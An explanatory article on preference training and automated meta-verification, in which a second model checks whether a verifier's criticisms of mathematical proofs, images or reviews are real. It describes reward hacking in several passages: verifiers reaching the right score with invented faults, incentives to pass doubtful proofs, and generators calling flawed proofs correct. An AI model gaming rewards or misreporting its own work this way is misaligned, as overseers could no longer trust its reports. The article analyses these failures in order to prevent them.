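# Automated meta-verification: reducing human labelling in preference-based training of language models

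## Preference training and where human labels enter it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Training on a large body of text gives it grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but does not reliably make it answer questions well. Developers work on that in a later stage, much of which relies on judgments that one answer is better than another. Methods that use such judgments to change the model are called preference training. At first people made nearly all the judgments. Models now make many of them, and they make their own mistakes. Automated meta-verification uses a second model to try to catch these mistakes by checking whether the first model's criticisms of an answer are real and justify the score it gave. It is called automated because it needs fewer human labels, though it still needs some.

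### From a preference pair to a reward

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the practical reason for collecting comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch.

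A few thousand pairs cannot directly grade the millions of new answers a model writes during training. So developers fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The usual link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

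Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training compares this prediction with the human label, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the answer the person chose. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

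The labels are noisy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), people who labelled the same comparisons agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

### Training the policy on that reward

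The policy, which is the language model being trained, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No person needs to read anything at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it, none with a human label.

The danger is that the reward model is only an approximation, and hard training against it can favour answers that score well without being better (reward hacking). The standard precaution is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. Write p for the probability the policy gives an answer and q for the probability the reference gives it. The quantity to maximise is then, on average,

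reward − β log(p/q)

where β sets how strict the penalty is. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times likelier than it was under the reference loses about 0.3 from its reward. The algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far any one update can move the policy.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the best possible policy under the penalised objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to q × exp(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Developers can therefore compute the loss directly from preference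 pairs, using β log(p/q) as the score. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. DPO still needs a preference judgment for every pair, so it does not reduce the number of labels required. The implied reward is also usually a poorer predictor of preferences than an explicit reward model, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

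Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward but drops PPO's "value model". That model, typically about as large as the policy, estimates how much reward to expect, so that an answer gets credit only for exceeding the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a baseline that takes less compute. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two get +1 and the last two −1. If all four earn the same reward, the group provides no signal. GRPO works with rewards from any source, which is why it appears so often in work on automated checking.

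### Three sources of judgment, 2017 to 2024

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. The agent learned most of the tasks from comparisons covering less than 1% of its activity, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

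By 2022 the same method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was being applied to language models at a much larger scale. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers and then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, so each ranking gave up to 36 pairs to compare. The reward-model dataset had 33,000 training prompts. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

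Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, aimed to replace part of this labour with written principles. The method has two stages. First, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, which the group named reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those picks become preference pairs. About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels that RLHF typically uses, but only for harmlessness. People still labelled the helpfulness data, and crowdworkers had written many of the provoking prompts. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc" way.

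*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, compared AI labels directly with human ones by training one policy on each. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those of a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, against 73% for the human-feedback policy. In helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. On harmlessness, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy. This is good evidence that AI labels can work about as well as human ones for short summaries and chat, where a general-purpose model can be expected to recognise quality. The study still relied on human judgment, since the researchers chose their labelling prompts by testing them against three to four thousand human preferences per task, and people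 ranked or rated the final outputs.

Another approach does not use preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a setup in which a fixed function checks the output, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key, and gives a set reward if it passes and zero if not. Unit tests can check code in a similar way. The human work is then in preparing the answer key or the tests. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model scored only on outcomes can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Mathematical proofs and essays also have no final number to compare with a key.

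### A marked essay

For much of what people want from a model, a person or another model has to read the whole answer and identify any faults. The terms for this work come from school marking.

Preference training can be compared to marking a student's history essay. The student corresponds to the policy, and the marking scheme corresponds to a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The marker corresponds to a verifier, which is any program or model that scores an answer and so supplies a reward. A machine that reads multiple-choice sheets would also count as a verifier. A marker who writes comments before deciding on a grade corresponds to a judge, which is a verifier that is itself a language model and gives reasons. The literature also calls this a "generative reward model".

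Meta-verification means checking whether the fault described in a marker's comment is real and, if so, whether it justifies the points taken off. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) define it this way for comments on mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The same checks can be applied to essays. If a marker takes off two points because the second paragraph gives a figure for bread prices with no source, a meta-verifier, which is a model that carries out these checks, decides whether the source is missing and whether the marking scheme takes off two points for that. The meta-verifier can have its own rubric for judging comments instead of essays. The idea predates the term, since Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had already trained OpenAI models to decide whether a given critique of a summary was valid and helpful.

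If a marker rejects a good essay, the error is a false negative, and the second reader can catch it if the marker's complaint is invented. If the marker accepts a bad essay, the error is a false positive. The second reader may be unable to catch this one, because a marker who overlooked the fault has left no comment to check.

### Four places where people work

People supply labour at four points in this process, and automation has reduced it unevenly.

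1. Someone writes the standard: instructions for labelers, a list of principles, a rubric, an answer key. This can be very short, as the ten or so principles of Constitutional AI were, but it cannot shrink to nothing. Bai and colleagues argue that developers always choose some set of principles, even if they leave it unwritten.
2. Someone labels training examples. The largest savings are here. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models on AI labels alone, and Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, matched the quality of fully human labelling with 6–7% of the human annotation effort.
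3. Someone checks the verifier against answers that people trust. Bai and colleagues tested their models on 438 comparisons. They had to write 217 of these specially, since models already scored well above 90% on the older set. The need for this work therefore does not simply fall as models improve. Meta-verification can take over part of it, though a meta-verifier may itself need human-scored examples to learn from.
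4. Someone evaluates the finished model. Ouyang, Bai, Lee and their colleagues all used human raters for this, including the two groups whose purpose was to do without human labels in training. A judge that helped to train a policy is a poor choice to grade it, because the policy may have learned that judge's particular blind spots.

### Is checking a finding easier than making it?

Meta-verification makes sense only if a model can check a stated fault more reliably than it can find one. This is plausible because a reader looking for faults has to search the whole answer without knowing what kind of mistake to look for, or whether there is one. A reader given a stated fault knows where to look and only has to decide whether the claim is right. Saunders and colleagues call the idea that checking is easier than finding a key assumption of using AI to help evaluators, and give the example of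 confirming a bug in a program. Shao and colleagues assert the same for proofs, but report no measurement comparing the two tasks.

The Hamiltonian cycle problem in computer science is a suggestive parallel. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route takes a single pass, but finding one may take an enormous search. In experiments in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to recognise such routes accurately but still could not produce them.

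Models show a somewhat similar pattern with facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could recall it. But when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked and still confirmed the old one as well, so verification could be wrong even though it was easier than recall. The paper also separates factual and computational tasks from aesthetic ones, which have no objective measure. Much preference labelling is closer to the aesthetic kind, so the assumption is hardest to test where developers might most like to use it.

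In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) went a step beyond checking answers and tested people on checking criticisms of answers. They gave 32 graduates sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered directly, some after reviewing two earlier attempts (first-level review), and some after reviewing two such reviews as well (second-level review). The last column below gives a majority vote among first-level reviews, with total effort roughly equal to that of the second-level review.

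| Task (% correct) | Direct answer | Review of answers | Review of reviews | Equal-effort vote among reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises at each level, which Wen and colleagues take as support for the assumption. The last column makes that support look weaker. One question in 64 is worth 1.6 points, so the second level beats the equal-effort vote by more than one question only in mathematics and figure puzzles. The participants were also answering the original question while seeing more and more of other people's work, which is not quite the same as deciding whether a particular criticism is true.

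Models did worse than people. On questions that Qwen2.5 14B often got wrong, its reviews reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both attempts under review were right, 55.5% when one was, and 1.1% when neither was. This looks more like agreeing with the attempts than checking them. Qwen2.5 14B is a small model with no special training as a critic, so the results are weak evidence about what a strong, purpose-trained meta-verifier can do. They do show that the human pattern does not automatically carry over to models, so developers have to test whether it holds for each model and each kind of task, against findings that people have already checked.

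## Training a model to check a verifier's findings

Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had people grade a verifier's findings on mathematical proofs and trained a meta-verifier on the grades. The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, came out in November 2025, and several later projects have reused or modified its reward. Proofs are well suited to this kind of grading because a mathematician can usually tell whether a step is wrong.

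### A verifier that learns from expert scores

Shao and colleagues gathered 17,503 problems from the large archive of contest mathematics on the website Art of Problem Solving. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Its first attempts tended to be terse and full of mistakes, so the researchers had it revise them over several rounds.

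Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap got 0. A proof that cited a published theorem also had to prove that theorem.

The verifier reads a problem, a proof and these scoring rules, with no model solution to compare against. It writes an analysis that lists any faults and then gives its own score. The first version of its reward had two factors. The format factor is 1 if the response contains a set phrase and a score in the required place, and 0 otherwise. The score factor is

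1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the expert gave a score of 0.5, the verifier receives 1 for a score of 0.5 and 0.5 for a score of 0 or 1. If the expert gave 0 and the verifier gave 1, the verifier receives 0. Training used GRPO to maximise the product of the two factors.

### The right score for an invented reason

Neither factor in the verifier's reward depends on whether the faults it reports exist. For example, an expert might give a proof 0.5 because its fifth step relies on an inequality it never proves, though the rest is correct. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but falsely claims that the second step divides by zero. Its reward is 1 × 1 = 1, the same as if it had found the real gap. Training can therefore reinforce inventing faults, as long as the scores match the expert's. Anyone who used that analysis to repair the proof would work on the wrong step.

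There is good evidence that models can reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs at university level, marking where each invalid proof goes wrong. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' annotations. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the rate dropped from 70.6% to 55.8%. Both are general-purpose models, so these results do not show that a score-only reward causes the problem, but they do show how often such a reward could miss faulty reasons.

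### Adding a third factor

Shao and colleagues addressed this by having experts grade the verifier's analyses as well as the proofs. Under the rubric for analyses, the experts check whether the proof contains the steps the analysis attributes to it, whether each reported fault exists, whether the wording is accurate, and whether the score follows from the faults. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the wording is wrong or the score does not fit them. Otherwise it gets 1.

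The researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades, using the same kind of reward as before (format, times one minus the gap from the expert's grade). They then put its grade into the verifier's own reward:

verifier's reward = format × score × meta

The table applies this to the proof with the unproved inequality, assuming that the format is correct and the meta-verifier follows its rubric without error.

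| What the verifier writes | Score factor | Meta factor | Reward without meta | Reward with meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real gap, score 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The invented division by zero, score 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both faults, score 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The real gap, score 0 (too harsh) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No faults, score 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row shows the loophole that is now closed, and the last row shows a limit of the method. The rubric counts an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors, so the meta factor penalises invented faults but not missed ones. Only the score factor penalises missed faults, and during training it requires an expert's score for the proof.

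The change also gives the verifier a reason to pass doubtful proofs, a side effect that follows from the arithmetic but that Shao and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the verifier cannot locate the gap in a proof that experts scored 0.5. Under the old reward, guessing at a fault and scoring the proof 0.5 earned 1, while passing the proof earned 0.5. Under the new reward, a wrong guess earns 0 and passing the proof still earns 0.5. If experts scored the proof 0, neither choice earns anything. To catch missed faults, Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on each new proof and use meta-verification to confirm the faults it reports.

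In the end they trained one model on both sets of expert scores, so that it could check both proofs and analyses of proofs. It is unclear how much expert work this took, because they don't report how many proofs or analyses the mathematicians scored. The 17,503 is the number of problems, most of which may never have had a human label.

### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

The finished verifier supplies the reward for the policy, which Shao and colleagues call the proof generator. They had noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they required every proof to come with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

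generator's reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

self-assessment score = (1 − |generator's own score − verifier's score|) × meta grade

The proof score is the verifier's score for the proof, and the meta grade comes from checking the self-assessment in the same way as any other analysis. When the format is correct, the main cases are as follows.

- A wrong proof that the generator admits is wrong, naming a real fault, earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24.
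- A wrong proof that it claims is correct earns 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 × 1 = 0.
- A correct proof that it recognises as correct earns 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 1.
- A correct proof in which it invents a fault earns 0.76, since the meta grade is 0.

A correct proof always earns at least 0.76, so the generator cannot gain by giving up and reporting failure. Accurate self-assessment gains the generator less when a proof is nearly correct. If the verifier scores the proof 0.5, the generator earns 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 for giving it the same score and 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 for rating it perfect, a difference of only 0.12.

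No expert reads the proofs at this stage, so a self-assessment counts as honest if it agrees with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fault, the generator receives the full reward of 1 for labelling the flawed proof correct. The mathematicians' judgment affects the generator only through what the verifier learned from it.

It is an open question whether the reward needs the self-assessment term. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model with largely the same reward but set the two weights to 1 and 0, which removes the term. Official graders gave their system's proofs 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system used separate runs of the model to check each proof, so it had less need for a generator that could judge its own work. Moshkov and colleagues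 also kept meta-verification in the data they used to fine-tune a second version of the model, where it made up 52,016 of the 414,890 synthetic examples.

### What improved, and who measured it

Shao and colleagues report that the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both quality figures. Its grades were also part of the verifier's reward, so training would raise them whether the analyses became more truthful or the verifier merely learned what the meta-verifier accepts. Expert grades on a sample of analyses from before and after this training would have separated these explanations, but the paper gives none. The verifier could also have raised the average by reporting fewer faults, since an analysis that reports no faults passes automatically. The steady score accuracy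 is some evidence against this, because a verifier that left out the faults in flawed proofs would have scored those proofs too high.

The results for the finished generator have different graders, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
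| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | Its own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Scores rose with further rounds of self-revision | Its own verifier |

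The expert-graded contest results are solid evidence that the whole system could write proofs, but weaker evidence for meta-verification in particular. For these contests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues do not report results for a generator trained without meta-verification, so its contribution to the scores is unknown. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a more general model, its Speciale variant, adopted the techniques and reached the gold threshold at IMO 2025 and CMO 2025. All these contest results are from 2025, and newer systems have surpassed them.

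The last two rows of the table are doubtful because the verifier that did the grading had also been used to train the generator. An independent model may not grade reliably either. At IMO 2026, Moshkov and colleagues' own verifier gave their submission about 32 points, as did three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) that graded the proofs afterwards and had no part in the competition run. The official graders gave 30. The entire difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the verifier and the other models gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each.

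In a separate test on 30 practice problems, one accepted proof passed all 24 checks by three versions of Nemotron, although a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Meta-verification of the kind Shao and colleagues built could not have helped, because it examines reported faults and the checks had reported none.

### A test against expert labels

Kong and colleagues come closer to measuring how much the third factor helps. They trained two versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B. One earned reward only for giving the right verdict on a proof, while the other also earned reward for the quality of its reasons. They compared both versions' verdicts with expert labels on 94 proofs that neither had seen in training.

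| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 66.1 | 72.1 |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject more bad proofs without making it harsher on good ones. This result is more persuasive than the rise from 0.85 to 0.96 because experts supplied the standard, but it is still small. A 4.8-point difference on a subset of 94 proofs is fewer than five proofs.

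Both kinds of training also lowered accuracy on valid proofs by about ten points, and adding further expert annotations, which covered more flawed proofs than valid ones, lowered it by another nine. Kong and colleagues recovered the loss by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and adding about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as correct examples. This raised acceptance of valid proofs from 56.8% to 81.4%, a far larger effect than the reward for reasons had.

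Their meta-verifier has an easier task than the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 because it compares the verifier's analysis with the expert's annotation of the same proof. Its grades agree with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. The annotation lists the real faults, so this meta-verifier can also mark down an analysis that misses one.

The drawback is that an expert must annotate every proof used this way. Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 annotations, each covering the whole proof and listing the fatal error, any repairable slips and suggested corrections. Shao and colleagues needed expert grades only to train their meta-verifier, which could then grade analyses of proofs that no person had read. This saves human labour but also makes the meta-verifier's accuracy harder to establish.

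### Pointing at faults in images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, apply the idea to images. Their verifier receives an image and the prompt it is supposed to match, and answers true or false. If it answers false, it must also show where the mismatch is. The reward is

format + verdict × (1 if the image really matches the prompt, otherwise location)

where the verdict factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct "true" therefore needs no reason, while a correct "false" earns nothing beyond the format reward unless the location is right too. This is the same asymmetry as in DeepSeekMath-V2.

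The verifier shows the location by drawing a box around the faulty region. A fixed rule can check this box, so no second language model is necessary. The rule divides the area where the verifier's box and the correct box overlap by the total area they cover, and gives a reward of 1 if the result is at least 0.6. Suppose the correct box is 100 pixels square and the verifier's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the ratio is 0.67 and the verifier's box passes. If it is 30 pixels too far to the right, the ratio is 7,000/13,000, or 0.54, and it fails.

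Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version in which the verifier describes the fault in words and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, checks whether the description means the same as a reference. They tested two verifiers on ViVerBench, a benchmark of true-or-false judgments about images. Their accuracy was 0.661 and 0.671 with boxes, and 0.662 and 0.670 with text. The abstract says that boxes outperform text, but these accuracies are nearly identical.

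Boxes do make training faster. Computing the reward took 0.021 milliseconds per sample, against 20.2 for text, and each training step was about a fifth shorter. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a fixed rule inherently prevents reward hacking, but no experiment in the paper measures reward hacking directly. Fluent writing cannot change a calculated area, but a box can land on the right object even when the verifier has not identified what is wrong with it.

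Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of combining the two rewards. Under the formula above, a verifier that gets the verdict wrong learns nothing about location from that example. If verdicts are right with probability p, the average learning signal for location is multiplied by p, so at p = 0.65 it falls by about a third. They prove that the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks at least as much. They therefore tried separate training, in which the verifier is rewarded only for verdicts on the whole dataset and only for boxes on a second copy of the mismatched examples. The last two columns below give the share of faults located correctly in 400 held-out mismatched images, half synthetic and half real.

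| Verifier and training | ViVerBench | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier 7B, at the start | 0.650 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| Combined reward | 0.661 | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| Separate rewards | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, at the start | 0.654 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Combined reward | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| Separate rewards | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.725 |

Separate rewards greatly improve the verifier's ability to find faults but barely improve its verdicts. They also remove the protection that multiplying rewards provided in DeepSeekMath-V2, since a correct verdict now earns full reward whatever the reason behind it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a correct rejection comes with a wrong box, which would show whether this matters.

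Zhang and colleagues also used the verifier's fault locations to correct images. They connected their final verifier to image generators that can edit a marked region, and let the pair revise each picture up to ten times. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.83 alone, 0.86 with the original Qwen3-VL 8B as its checker, and 0.88 with the trained version. Most of that gain came from having any checker. On T2I-CoreBench, which tests complex scenes, the same three set-ups scored 0.782, 0.787 and 0.800, so most of the gain there came from training the checker. The editing models often changed parts of the picture outside the marked region, which limits how much a better verifier can help.

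Two methods produced the training boxes without human labelling. In one, GPT-5 described an image, altered the description so that it no longer matched, and marked the affected region. In the other, the segmentation program SAM 2.1 outlined the objects in an image and the researchers erased one, so they already knew where the fault was. Planting faults removes the need for human labels wherever it is possible. The risk is that planted faults may be easier to spot than the mistakes image generators make on their own.

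### Other kinds of findings

Several projects check the reasons a judge gives for preferring one answer to another. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an additional verifier lowers the judge's training reward when the judge reaches a correct preference through flawed logic. *R-Align* (2026) compares the judge's reasons with a reference rationale, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses key points drawn from a small set of human critiques.

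Others use the check to filter finished output. *HalluJudge* (2026) deals with automated code review, in which a model comments on programmers' changes and sometimes describes problems that the code does not have. On software projects at Atlassian, the best method tested had a precision and a recall of 0.85, meaning that about 85% of the comments it flagged were invented and it caught about 85% of the invented ones. The check is meant to spare developers from reading false complaints, and its results are not used in training.

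*DIAGPaper* (2026) describes a similar filter for AI reviews of scientific papers. One agent plays the author and uses evidence from the paper's text to challenge each weakness that the reviewing agents claim to have found. This removes roughly 40 to 60% of the claimed weaknesses. We can't tell from this percentage alone whether the filter removes the right ones, because an agent defending a paper could also argue away a real flaw.

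*OS-Themis* (2026), on agents that operate apps on a screen, has the design most directly aimed at missed faults. A verifier agent looks at screenshots from before and after each important step and decides whether the step succeeded. A reviewer agent then compares these findings with the overall task, raises objections, and sends the findings back for another look. A judge agent gives the final verdict. In one example, an agent failed to edit a note in a text editor as the task required, and checking its individual actions would not have uncovered the problem. Unlike the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, the reviewer can object when the verifier has reported nothing wrong. But it then has to search for faults itself, so it loses some of the advantage of only having to check a stated fault.

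## Labelling new outputs automatically by repeated checking

A meta-verifier can help label proofs that no person has graded. Shao and colleagues needed such labels because their generator improved with each training iteration, and its newer proofs contained mistakes that the verifier could miss in a single attempt. These proofs were valuable for training the verifier further, but grading them by hand took longer as the mistakes became subtler.

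At first, the researchers ran the verifier several times on each proof and showed experts the faults it reported. The experts only had to confirm or dismiss them, a task the meta-verifier could already do. In the last two training iterations, an automatic procedure replaced the experts.

### The procedure

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof, each ending in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
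2. For every analysis that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5), the meta-verifier makes m separate assessments. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority of them support its findings.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If there is no confirmed fault in any analysis, the proof gets a label of 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to a human expert.

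Suppose n is 16, m is 5 and k is 2. Eleven analyses pass a proof, three score it 0.5 and two score it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms both analyses that scored it 0, the label is 0. If it confirms none of the five analyses that scored it below 1, the label is 1. If it confirms only one of the two that scored it 0, the proof goes to step 5. On a literal reading, this happens even if all three analyses that scored it 0.5 are confirmed, because step 3 uses only the lowest score.

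Shao and colleagues don't give their values of n, m or k, or say how many proofs they labelled this way. The 64 analyses per proof in their contest runs are a separate setting. Their most important claim for replacing human labels is that quality checks found the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but they give no agreement rate or sample size.

### What repetition can achieve

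Some illustrative rates show why the procedure could work. If one analysis finds a real fault 30% of the time, 16 independent analyses all miss it with probability 0.7^16, or about 0.3%. If one meta-check is right 80% of the time, a majority of five independent checks is right about 94% of the time.

Together, these rates give each analysis of a flawed proof a 28% chance of producing a confirmed fault. With 16 analyses, about 0.5% of flawed proofs have no confirmed fault and wrongly get a 1. Another 3% have exactly one confirmed fault, so with k = 2 they go to step 5. The remaining 96% have at least two and get a low label, provided the analyses agree on the score.

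The meta-checks matter more for correct proofs. If one analysis in ten invents a fault, 81% of correct proofs will have at least one invented fault after 16 analyses. After the meta-checks, only about 9% still have one. With k set to 2, at most 0.4% of correct proofs get a low label, and the procedure sets aside nearly all the rest of that 9%.

### Faults that every analysis misses

These calculations treat the analyses as independent, although the analyses all come from one model reading the same proof. Suppose that 5% of flawed proofs contain a fault that the model cannot detect, and that each analysis has a 30% chance of finding the fault in each of the others. The table gives the share of flawed proofs in which no analysis finds the fault.

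| Analyses per proof | All faults visible | 5% of faults invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71.5% |
| 4 | 24% | 27.8% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 64 | Almost 0% | 5.0% |

However large n is, the 5% stays.

In practice, repeated checks can be very far from independent. In a test on 94 held-out proofs, Kong and colleagues' best verifier rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs in a single pass. Requiring all eight passes to accept a proof raised this to 85.0%. Eight independent passes, each with the single-pass rejection rate, would have missed fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000, but the actual passes missed 15%. Acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas independent passes would have cut it to about 19%. The eight passes mostly gave the same verdict on a given proof, whether that verdict was right or wrong.

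This matters most for the label of 1, because that label requires only repeated failure to find a fault, whereas a low label requires k analyses in which the faults they report have survived a check.

The damage also depends on how many of the new proofs are flawed. With the illustrative rates above and the 5% blind spot, if half the proofs are flawed, about 6% of those labelled correct are wrong. If nine in ten are flawed, as may happen on very hard problems, about 35% are. Training on these labels then rewards the verifier for passing the flawed proofs whose errors it could not detect.

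### Searching more widely

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of labour against trusted labels. Their method, OSVerify, looks for errors in the whole proof, then splits it into smaller parts and checks each one. A validator judges every proposed error 16 times, and the method rejects the proof if the validator confirms any one error as real and serious in enough of those judgments. The comparison method takes 16 votes on the proof as a whole. Both methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a weak model chosen to imitate problems at the edge of a model's ability.

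The figures below are the percentages of invalid proofs rejected when each method may reject at most 5% of valid ones.

| Benchmark | Votes on whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate contest) | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |

More votes on the whole proof did not close the gap. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 changed the rejection rate from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. These figures come from a separate run, so the starting points differ slightly from the table. Rejecting a proof after any single objection did not solve the problem either, because it rejected more than 10% of the valid proofs on each benchmark.

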